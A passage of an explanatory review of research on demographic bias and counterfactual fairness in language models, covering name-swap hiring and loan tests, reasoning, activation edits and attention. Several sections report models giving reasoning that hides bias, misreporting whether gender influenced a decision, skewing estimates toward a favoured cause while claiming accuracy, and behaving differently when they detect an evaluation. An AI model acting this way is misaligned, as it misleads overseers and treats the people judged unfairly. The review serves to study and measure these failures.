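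Even here, the model may have made the inference only because the author asked for it. Current wealth is also not very relevant to what a job should pay, so a model could reasonably infer it and still leave it out of a salary recommendation. But when the author steered three smaller open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B) by pushing their representation of the user towards higher socioeconomic status, the salaries they recommended rose by 141%.

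For matters of taste, the large models did adapt to what they inferred. They recommended more romance when a book request had an emoji and a chatty tone, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When the author asked the models to describe the user, they described the chatty one as probably a woman. The tone alone might explain the choice of books, but the author guesses that training left social associations in place and changed when they may influence an answer, with a boundary somewhere between harm and preference.

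Some models don't block every inferred attribute from influencing consequential decisions. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) found that models encoded users' gender, race and class from indirect cues, and that these representations influenced the models' career recommendations. Commercial models would refuse a question such as what career someone can have "as a woman" but still act on gender when they inferred it from context.

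## The view that written reasoning corrects the answer

The explanations so far concern how the network computes an answer in a single pass. Many current models first write out their reasoning, often in hundreds of tokens. This gives a model another way to treat two applicants alike. It might initially lean towards different decisions, write for each applicant that the name is irrelevant and the income is too low for the loan, and then deny both. The fairness would then come from the generated text, and the same model might be unfair if it had to answer without reasoning first.

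The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ can be written as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

where $r$ runs over all the reasoning texts that the model could write. Swapping a name can change the reasoning that the model is likely to write, which is the first factor. It can also change the answer that follows a given piece of reasoning, which is the second, because the name is still in the prompt and attention heads can still copy from it. For reasoning to correct the answer, it has to lead to the same conclusion for both names and outweigh whatever the name still contributes directly.

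### Answers with and without reasoning

The view predicts that some counterfactual pairs get different answers when the model responds at once and the same answer when it reasons. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) sorts pairs in a way that tests this:

| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer without reasoning | Both agree | Flip created |
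| Different answers without reasoning | Flip resolved | Both flip |

Only the flips that reasoning resolves support the view. Comparing overall flip rates can hide them, since the rate would stay the same if reasoning resolved 60 flips and created 60 others. According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning creates more biases than it resolves. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave the same answer to both versions when it answered directly, but different answers after writing biased reasoning.

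Pairs can also move between these cells by chance. If 10% of pairs flipped at random in each condition, about 9% would appear resolved and another 9% created, so the counts should be compared with those from repeated runs of the same prompts.

Some models do become much less biased when they reason. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, had models assign words to one of two groups, for example by writing "Ben" or "Julia" next to words about careers and families. The score is 1 if every assignment follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern and −1 if every assignment goes against it. Averaged over 15 stereotypes, the scores were as follows:

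| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two different models.

Reasoning did not reduce every kind of association. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no significant change in any model. They suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers emphasised in training, which cover race and gender but not words like "restore". Reasoning might bring in these values from the start, or the model might first arrive at the stereotyped answer and then suppress it. Only the second would be a correction,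 and the scores can't distinguish the two.

The effect also varies between studies. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* and found that chain-of-thought reasoning did not significantly reduce such associations.

### Attention heads that drive unfair answers

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about what reasoning changes inside a model. The researchers asked eight models 2,516 questions, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. One version of each prompt told the model to answer without reasoning, and the other ended with "Let's think step by step". Another model judged each response unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined to generalise. With a single question, reasoning reduced unfair answers by 62% to 92%, depending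 on the model.

To find the heads responsible, Han and colleagues gave each head $h$ in layer $l$ a token-to-head contribution score:

$$S_h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[\left(W_{O,h}^{(l)}\, z_{r,h}^{(l)}\right)^\top \bar{v}_{\text{ref}}\right]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of response tokens and $z_{r,h}^{(l)}$ is what the head gathers at token $r$. The matrix $W_{O,h}^{(l)}$ converts this into the vector the head adds to the hidden state. The reference direction $\bar{v}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the first few tokens of the response. The dot product measures how far the head pushes towards that response, and the brackets with the plus sign replace negative values with zero. For example, if the dot products at three tokens are 2, −1 and 1, the score is $(4 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 1.7$.

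They standardised the scores within each layer and picked out the heads that ranked near the top for unfair responses but not for fair ones. Then they masked these heads by setting their output to zero. They did this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both for single questions and for dialogues that split the question over two turns. The table shows the percentage of unfair answers:

| Model and dialogue | Direct answer | Direct, heads masked | Reasoning | Reasoning, heads masked |
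|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one turn | 57.9 | 28.5 | 22.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen, one turn | 31.7 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama, two turns | 47.5 | 18.7 | 26.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, two turns | 83.1 | 53.6 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

Across the four rows, masking the chosen heads reduced unfair answers by 49.4% for direct answers and by 40.3% for answers with reasoning. Masking random heads didn't have this effect and sometimes made the answers less fair. The chosen heads therefore contribute to the unfair answers. They also contribute to other tasks, since masking them lowered Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.8% to 52.1%.

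Han and colleagues conclude that these heads are active in direct answers and largely dormant when the model reasons, but their results fit this poorly. Masking the heads removed 40% of the unfair answers that remained with reasoning, so the heads still mattered there. In a preliminary test on Qwen, they masked heads in the last layer that gave high attention in unfair responses. This changed the unfairness score by up to 17 points for direct answers and up to 60 points with reasoning. If the heads were largely dormant during reasoning, the change should have been smaller with reasoning, unless the two conditions involved different heads. They also describe both changes as increases in unfairness, although masking biased heads should reduce it.

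Reasoning must also do more than suppress these heads. On average, 55% of direct answers were unfair. Masking the heads lowered the unfair share to 28%, while reasoning without masking lowered it to 14.5%.

The questions limit what the study can show about counterfactual invariance. Each one asks the model to choose between groups, so there is no pair of applicants for whom the model's answers can be compared. A fair response usually explains why the question is bad, but the direct prompt discourages explanations, so part of the gap may come from that instruction. Han and colleagues partly address this with the BBQ benchmark, where they report that refusing doesn't help. Unfairness there was 13.6% for direct answers, 7.2% with reasoning and 5.5% with masking.

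### More balanced attention, but not always fairer answers

A second study, which also looked inside the models, found less benefit from reasoning. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, gave five open models questions from four gender bias benchmarks, such as "Who consistently misses bill payments?" The options were women, men and some version of "not enough information", which was always correct. On SocioEconomicQA, the benchmark that includes this question, the percentage of correct answers changed as follows:

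| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 31.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.9 | 77.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.1 | 68.3 |

Reasoning helped the two models that did worst without it and hurt the other three. Another table in the paper shows much smaller declines for the two Qwen2.5 models. Reasoning also didn't consistently narrow the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers. On StereoSet, another of the benchmarks, Llama gave more correct answers with reasoning, but its gap grew from 15 to 20 percentage points.

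The experiment may underestimate what reasoning can do, since Pearman and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 200 tokens. QwQ was trained to reason at length and often needs far more, so it may have given some answers before finishing its reasoning.

To see what reasoning did to attention, they calculated a stereotype attention score for each head:

$$\text{SAS} = \sum_i (A_{i,s} + A_{i,a}) \log\frac{A_{i,s}}{A_{i,a}}$$

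where $A_{i,s}$ and $A_{i,a}$ are the attention weights that token $i$ gives to the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical option. Weights of 0.2 and 0.1 contribute about 0.21, and weights of 0.15 each contribute nothing, although the total attention is 0.3 in both cases. In the three Qwen-family models, clusters of heads had strongly positive scores when the model gave a stereotyped answer, negative scores when it gave the opposite answer, and scores near zero when it chose neither. Reasoning brought the scores closer to zero overall. Pearman and colleagues attribute this to more balanced attention, not less attention, which counts against both the low-attention view and the idea that biased heads fall dormant.

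However, they calculated the scores after adding the model's answer to the prompt, so some of the imbalance may result from the answer instead of causing it. They didn't intervene on the heads to find out.

Pearman and colleagues also conclude that gender bias remains in the hidden states after reasoning, but their probes are weak evidence for this. They trained the probes to predict from the hidden state at the answer token whether the model's own answer was stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neither. That hidden state would contain information about the option the model had just chosen, whether or not the model still represented any bias. The probes were often accurate, but many had little data, and the StereoSet test set had only about 40 examples. A probe for gender at a token before the answer would be more relevant.

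Pearman and colleagues' analysis of the reasoning suggests a different explanation for the improvements. They labelled 257 reasoning texts by hand and trained classifiers to label 27,308 more. Logically sound reasoning was about equally common before biased and unbiased answers. The only behaviour associated with unbiased answers was acknowledging that the prompt didn't give enough information. Some texts for ambiguous BBQ questions contained sentences from the benchmark's unambiguous versions, so the models had probably seen BBQ in training. Openly biased statements appeared only for SocioEconomicQA, which they say was released after all five models' training cutoffs.

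Familiarity with the tests can't explain all of the improvement, because Llama and Mistral also improved on SocioEconomicQA. But it may explain why reasoning seems to correct bias more reliably on well-known tests.

### Whether the text reveals the mechanism

A model can write that gender is irrelevant whether or not gender affects its decision, so writing this doesn't show that its reasoning corrected the answer.

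Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, tested this with 3,600 dilemmas in which two people propose decisions that favour different values, such as security and self-direction. They swapped the two people's genders and left everything else unchanged. Seven models changed their decision in 5.6% to 9.9% of the dilemmas, which means they sided with the same gender both times. Depending on the model, 69% to 99% of these changes favoured the woman's proposal, whereas random changes would favour men and women equally often.

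After each decision, the models had to state whether gender influenced it. In every pair where GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Max changed its decision, it reported no influence for at least one of the two versions. Two Llama models did this in less than 7% of such pairs and usually reported an indirect influence. The Llama models' reports are informative only if they reported indirect influence less often when the decision stayed the same.

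These results show that a model's account of its decision can be wrong, but they don't show that reasoning can't correct an answer. The prompt asked for the decision before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't change the decision. Each run also included only one version of the dilemma, so the model couldn't compare its two decisions. Other researchers have found hiring bias that chain-of-thought reasoning did not reveal.

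Reasoning can also differ when the answer stays the same. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, had GPT-4.1 reason about medical cases that differed only in the patient's pronouns. They created about 23,000 versions for each set of pronouns, partly by removing one important symptom at a time. They converted each reasoning text into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity within each pair. The similarity averaged about 0.85 and was below roughly 0.73 to 0.75 in the least similar 5% of pairs. In a sample of pairs around that threshold, GPT-4.1 sometimes emphasised a different symptom, considered steps in a different order or left out a treatment step, even when the diagnosis didn't change.

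This could mean that the pronouns affected the reasoning but not the conclusion. However, Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison with paraphrases or repeated runs of the same prompt, and two runs with the same pronouns might also have a similarity of 0.85. Because the measure covers the whole text, it can't show whether the reasoning started out different and then converged, as a correction would require.

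### Longer reasoning for counter-stereotypical pairings

The length of the reasoning may be more revealing than its content. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words. Lee and Lai told models to categorise men under "career" and women under "family", or the other way round, then gave them a name such as Steve and counted the reasoning tokens before the answer. In *When AI Hesitates* (2026), Lai describes this count as the amount of effort the model puts into a response.

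Four of the five models generally wrote more when the instruction went against the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 53% more on average. The same happened when the instruction paired insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily indicate prejudice.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse for gender and race, writing more when the instruction followed the stereotype. It also refused 21% of all requests and named the psychological test in 16% of its reasoning texts. Lee and Lai suspect that its safety training is responsible, but recognising the test doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Claude named it more often in the condition where it wrote less.

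A model that follows the instruction has no decision to make, so the study doesn't measure counterfactual invariance. But it does show that associations can affect how a model reaches an answer even when the instruction fixes what the answer should be. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *The First Impression Problem*. They found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they encounter a question, and tend to reason excessively when their later reasoning conflicts with that guess.

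The same thing could happen in a mortgage decision. If an applicant's name shifted the model's first guess towards denial but the credit details supported approval, the model might write more before approving that applicant than before approving one who differed only in name. Extra length alone wouldn't prove that the reasoning corrected the first guess, because an unusual name might also lengthen the reasoning. But if the reasoning did correct it, stopping the reasoning early should make the two decisions differ.

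## The view that the invariance comes from the test

A model may treat two people alike only in the test, in which case it would have no general fairness mechanism for the earlier explanations to describe. The prompt may be too simple to bring out a difference, the cue to the attribute may be too weak, or the model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. A longer prompt, a different cue or ordinary use would then reveal a difference that the test missed.

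### Simple and realistic hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. Karvonen and Marks asked eight models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They used 111 real CVs and changed only the applicant's name and details that match it, such as pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, and most of their results are averages over the four.

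With simple prompts, the four open models selected Black and White applicants for interviews at rates within about 2 percentage points of each other. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The largest average gap was 12 points, and gaps reached 15 points with some individual instructions.

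The gaps always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's careers page praises diversity, which might have encouraged this, but deleting those passages made little difference. A description of Palantir, a data analysis company, led to gaps in the same direction.

When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the gap seen with Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%. Without that rule, the test would have made written reasoning appear to correct the bias.

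The bias was not visible in the reasoning either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a factor. They also looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same CV. It criticised the CV's format and the applicant's long military and government career both times, but treated these as decisive only for Todd Baker. Each text is plausible by itself, so a reader would notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

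### Colleges as a proxy for race

Employers sometimes remove names from applications to prevent discrimination. To test whether this would help, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or had mostly White students (Georgetown and Emory). When the prompt included details about Meta, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

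A college's name also suggests prestige and a social background, and Morehouse admits only men, so the gap might not be a response to race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't isolate race completely. Their best evidence is that an edit to the models' activations, based on names in a separate set of scenarios, also reduced the gap between colleges. This suggests that the models represent the two cues in partly the same way.

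### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

The edit works as follows for race, and in the same way for gender:

1. Run the model on short artificial scenarios about people from two groups. At each layer, average the activations over all tokens for each group, which gives $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Take the difference between the averages and divide each entry by its standard deviation $\sigma$ across activations, so that a few entries with very large values don't dominate:

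$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

   The constant $\epsilon = 0.0001$ prevents division by zero. Rescaling $\tilde{d}$ to length 1 gives the direction $u$.

3. Find how far each group's average extends in this direction, and take the midpoint:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right)$$

4. When the model reads a job application, replace every activation $v$ with

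$$v' = v - \sum_{k \in \{\text{race, gender}\}} \left(v \cdot u_k - b_k\right) u_k$$

Suppose the two groups' averages are at 3 and 5 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 4. Leaving gender aside, the edit moves activations at 4.7 and 3.2 to 4. The two applications then no longer differ in that direction, while everything at right angles to it stays the same. Karvonen and Marks apply this edit at every token and in every layer.

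A simpler edit sets the value to zero instead of the midpoint. It worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers. Zero may be far from the model's usual values in that direction, whereas the midpoint lies between two of them.

The midpoint edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. Other researchers had earlier tried to erase race from two smaller models, but their method only roughly halved the bias and transferred poorly between prompt templates. The directions used in the midpoint edit came from artificial scenarios and still worked on real CVs. It is less certain that such directions contain only race or gender, and removing a gender direction has had opposite results in different studies.

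The table shows the share of applicants each model chose to interview and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before and after the edit.

| Model | Simple prompts | Realistic prompts | Realistic, edited | MMLU | MMLU, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 32.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% | 77.3% | 76.2% |
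| Gemma-3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The loss in accuracy was small except for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates under realistic prompts mainly to correcting the bias, but the edit must also have changed something else about how that model judges applicants. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group to the other's level would increase the overall interview rate by only 6 points, and it rose by 13.5.

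### How much easy decisions explain

The interview rates also suggest one reason why simple prompts show so little bias. Gemma-2 accepted 95% of applicants, so few were close enough to rejection for a name to matter. If a name shifts the log-odds of an interview by a small amount $\delta$, the interview rate $p$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

For Gemma-2, $p(1-p)$ is 0.046 with simple prompts and 0.162 with realistic ones. The same shift in log-odds from the name would therefore produce a gap about 3.6 times as large with realistic prompts, even if the model treated names the same way in both cases. For the other three models, the factor is about 2.

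This calculation is rough because it treats all applicants as equally likely to get an interview. It still doesn't explain much of the increase in Mistral's gap, which grew more than fivefold. The added context probably made the name more influential as well as making more decisions close. The selective hiring rule also fits this account, since it makes the decision harder without making the prompt look less like a test.

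An extreme version of the same problem occurs when a system can't tell good applicants from bad ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms used to screen CVs and found that some appeared neutral because they failed to distinguish meaningfully between candidates.

A model can still have information about race when its decisions are easy. Karvonen and Marks derived their race direction from scenarios much like the simple prompts, and it still helped reduce bias in the realistic ones. In an exploratory analysis, they also used a faster approximation of activation patching to find which sparse autoencoder features influenced decisions. Models with more race- and gender-related features among the influential ones tended to become more biased in realistic prompts. They tested few models and had many ways to run the analysis, so they draw no firm conclusion. If the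 pattern holds, researchers could partly predict a model's bias in realistic prompts while its answers to the simple ones are still equal.

### A name and a way of writing

A model may also appear invariant because the researchers chose a cue that has little effect. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other used direct statements, "I" and neutral adjectives. Most human ratings confirmed that the rewrites still asked for the same thing.

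The four models in the study generally answered the first style in plainer language, especially in emails and job applications. GPT-4's answers to it were also less formal. Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity, while the effect of style stayed about the same. The model would have appeared invariant to gender in a test that varied only the name.

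It is less clear that the models were responding to gender, since they might simply answer casual requests more casually. Van Koevering and Field checked whether the answers mirrored the requests, and found that a request's score on a measure such as readability explained at most 34% of the variation in the answer's score on the same measure. This rules out simple copying as the full explanation, but a model could still use plainer language in response to "maybe" and "we" without inferring anything about who wrote them. The effect could disadvantage women either way, since style is a proxy for gender, but a mechanism that blocks gender would be expected to prevent it only if the model infers gender.

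To investigate this, they trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B. The probes identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, both at their best at layer 5. The abstract concludes that names and style are encoded in the same representational space, which suggests a shared mechanism. But the detailed analysis describes them as largely orthogonal, meaning they occupy separate directions within the layer. Both descriptions are compatible with the probes doing best at the same layer.

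The probes used an average over all the tokens in a prompt, which dilutes a single name much more than a style that runs through the whole text. The two accuracies therefore do not show that the model represents names weakly.

The college experiment by Karvonen and Marks suggests a more direct test. Researchers could derive a gender direction from names, remove it while the model answers prompts in the two styles, and check whether the answers become more alike. If they do, the model is using style partly as a sign of gender. If they don't, even though the same edit removes a known effect of names, the model is more likely responding to the style itself.

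### Irrelevant context

The sentences around a prompt can change the result too. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models choose a pronoun in 360 short sentences. In one, a mechanic tells a customer that "he" or "she" has finished a repair, and nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender. The researchers then put another sentence before it, about the same two people, in which a pronoun revealed the customer's gender.

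The customer's gender is irrelevant to the mechanic's, but in every model a feminine pronoun for the first person mentioned made a feminine pronoun for the second more likely. The effect was especially strong in GPT OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, which had shown very little overall preference when given each sentence by itself. A researcher who used only isolated sentences would have identified it as the neutral model.

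Context did not always make the models look worse. In isolated sentences, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. With the extra sentence, nearly all of these correlations disappeared. So a more natural setting can hide a stereotype that a simple test detects, and doesn't necessarily reveal more bias.

Kumar and colleagues argue that many of these biases aren't stable quantities that context merely shifts up or down. In 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, they found a dependence on context that a general tendency to repeat the earlier pronoun couldn't explain. This share also depended on the prompt, and for GPT OSS 20B it was over a quarter when the masculine option came first but 3% when the feminine option did. The study didn't include a comparison with people, who might also be influenced by the earlier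 pronoun. Because the models inferred gender instead of making decisions about people, the results are more a warning about how to measure bias than evidence about counterfactual fairness.

### Recognising a test

Two applications that differ only in a name look like an experiment to anyone familiar with research on discrimination. A model normally sees only one of them at a time, but a short, tidy prompt with a distinctive name might be enough for it to recognise the test. This would explain the invariance only if the model can recognise fairness tests, does so without being asked, and changes its answers as a result.

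There is good evidence that models can distinguish evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from both and asked them to identify the evaluations. The models rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evaluations included transcripts from Discrim-Eval, the collection that Karvonen and Marks drew on for their artificial scenarios. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models make this distinction unprompted or whether it affects their behavior.

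Evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour comes mostly from outside fairness. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate came out on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. If $p$ is the share of estimates on the side that helps the good cause, averaged over prompts in which that side is above and below the threshold, the bias is

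$$\text{bias} = 2\,(p - 0.5)$$

The score is 0 if the bet has no effect on a model's estimates and 1 if the estimates always favour the good cause. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so around 90% of their estimates favoured the cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. The Claude models' reasoning usually contained assertions that they were being accurate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold, and its reasoning again included the claim that the bet had no influence.

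Betley and colleagues then began with a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. This reduced the bias in almost every model they tried. The bias fell nearly to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and became slightly negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The experiment shows that a model with a substantial bias can look unbiased when it believes it is being tested. This result applies only partly to demographic fairness, because the bias came from the models' values about good and bad causes rather than from anyone's race or gender. The two kinds of bias might be related. Betley and colleagues describe the hiring results of Karvonen and Marks as the closest earlier example of what they found, and a preference for applicants from disadvantaged groups could reflect a model's values about fairness. If so, a similar note might shrink the hiring gap, but this is an untested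 guess.

Besides revealing a test, the note told the model that its behaviour was under examination, which may work much like an instruction to be careful. Betley and colleagues conclude that hidden awareness of being tested probably did not cause the bias, because if it had, the explicit note would have made no difference. The same reasoning suggests that these models weren't already behaving as they would in an announced test.

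Adding such a note would reveal little about a model that already gives equal answers, because there is no gap to reduce. Researchers would instead have to make the model less aware of the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) shows that steering can do this. On a set of harmful requests, the open reasoning model QwQ showed awareness of being evaluated 22.9% of the time, and steering could lower this to zero or raise it to 54.7%. No published study appears to have used this method on counterfactual pairs about people. If lowering awareness made the answers diverge, and steering of the same strength in an unrelated direction did not, that would be strong evidence that the invariance depended on recognising the test.

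### Transparent and disguised tests of demographic bias

Two studies come closer to testing this for race and gender. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied how clearly a prompt signalled a test or a focus on gender. Prompts that looked more like an evaluation of gender bias produced different proportions of male and female answers. The signals also changed the wording, so a paraphrase baseline would help show how much of the difference came from the apparent purpose.

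Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. In the transparent version, the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each person described a different situation, and the names rotated among the situations across prompts so that the study could still separate the effect of race from that of the situation.

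The average racial disparity was $36 in the transparent version, where the models overwhelmingly divided the money equally, and $121 in the disguised version. The models did respond to information that could reasonably be relevant. For example, whether a person had lost their job through weak sales or heavy drinking affected the allocations several to ten times as much as demographic differences did. The small racial disparities therefore don't come from a general failure to distinguish between requests.

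A simpler explanation than evaluation awareness also fits Lukk's results. If several identical requests appear side by side, an equal split is the obvious answer whether or not the model suspects a test. When the requests differ, the model has to decide who needs more, and a name can influence that decision. The transparent format also differs from most tests of counterfactual fairness, in which the model sees only one member of a pair at a time and can't notice that they match.

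The results also depended on the task. The models gave people from ethnic minorities higher ratings when judging requests one at a time, but ranked some of these groups lower when comparing requests side by side. The average difference between groups across both tasks could be near zero even though neither result was neutral.

### Invariance within a limited range

One can accept all of this evidence and still think the invariance needs explaining. If a model gives the same answers to both members of a pair in simple prompts, something in its computation produces those matching answers.

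What researchers can find in the model depends on why the test found no difference. If the model detects tests and withholds a biased answer, it suppresses the attribute under certain conditions, and researchers can look for the parts that detect a test and block the bias. If the decisions were too easy, the names may have moved the margin without changing any answers. Researchers would then have to explain why the margin was so large, and the explanation wouldn't need a component that protects against bias. The measurement may instead have been too coarse to register a difference in the answers, and this is the only one of the three cases with no invariance to explain.

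A claim about invariance should therefore state its range. One way to write it is

$$|\Delta_c| \le m \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the gap between the groups in context $c$, $m$ is the equivalence margin, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contexts that the claim covers. Besides the task and the cue, the set has to specify how selective the decision is and any instructions against bias. Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts support a claim about models that have been told not to discriminate, which may not hold without that instruction.

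The claim also has to specify the model version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years, with 24,024 pairs of applications per model for race, and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between older and newer generations. If the change was gradual, a model could have shown almost no gap just because it was released partway through.

Gemma-3 12B had almost equal approval rates in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study, but it favoured Black applicants in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring prompts. Whatever kept names from affecting its mortgage decisions therefore can't be a general filter that removes race from everything the model does. An explanation of the mortgage result has to account for why the mechanism works there but fails when the model reads a CV for a job at Meta.

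## Whether low attention means low influence

If Gemma-3 12B lets names affect hiring decisions but not mortgage decisions, it may be attending less to the name when it decides on a loan. Comparing the attention weights in the two tasks could show whether it does, but lower weights would explain the difference in decisions only if a low weight means that the name has little influence. Researchers have argued about that since 2019.

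Consider one attention head updating the final token. Let $\alpha$ be the weight it gives to the first name, and let $v$ be that name's value vector, in the form that the head adds to the final token's hidden state. Primes mark the second name. Swapping the names changes the name's contribution by

$$\alpha' v' - \alpha v = \alpha\,(v' - v) + (\alpha' - \alpha)\,v'$$

The first term comes from a difference in what the head copies, and the second from a difference in how much it copies. An attention map can show only the second difference.

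The weights add up to 1, so a higher weight on the name leaves less for the other tokens. If $m$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, the head's whole output changes by

$$\Delta = \alpha' v' - \alpha v + (\alpha - \alpha')\,m$$

If neither weight is above $\epsilon$ and no value vector is longer than $R$, each of the three terms has length at most $\epsilon R$, so the total change is at most $3\epsilon R$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 5$, this bound is 0.15.

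A low attention weight on the name guarantees that changing the name will have only a small effect on the head's output if two conditions hold. The value vectors must be limited in length, and no other token can have picked up information about the name in an earlier layer. Even then, the decision could change if it was a close call or if later layers amplified the difference.

### How a name can matter despite a low weight

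Both conditions can fail. The first fails, for example, when a head gives the name a weight of 0.01 and the income a weight of 0.5, but the name's value vector has length 50 and the income's has length 0.5. The name then contributes $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$ and the income $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the name contributes twice as much as the income with a fiftieth of the weight.

How much the swap changes the head's output also depends on the vectors' directions. If the second name's vector is just as long as the first's but points the opposite way, the output changes by 1.0. If the two vectors are nearly identical, the output barely changes, however long they are.

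For the second, suppose that the word "applicant" comes shortly after the name. In layer 3, "applicant" gives the name a weight of 0.6. In layer 20, the final token gives "applicant" a weight of 0.5 and the name a weight of zero. If $w$ is what "applicant" held before, and one ignores the matrices that transform the vectors along the way, then

$$h_{\text{applicant}} = w + 0.6\,v, \qquad \text{final token receives } 0.5\,h_{\text{applicant}} = 0.5\,w + 0.3\,v$$

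Swapping the names changes what the final token receives by $0.3\,(v' - v)$, although the final token does not attend to the name. Blocking attention from the final token to the name would have no effect.

A researcher could look for such routes by multiplying the weights along each one, which gives $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ here. Attention rollout works roughly like this, but it ignores the value vectors, so it doesn't solve the first problem.

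### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate began with older networks, in which a recurrent encoder reads the text word by word in both directions and a single attention layer then weighs the resulting hidden states. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with the highest weights were responsible for such a network's predictions on tasks such as classifying film reviews, answering questions about news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital records.

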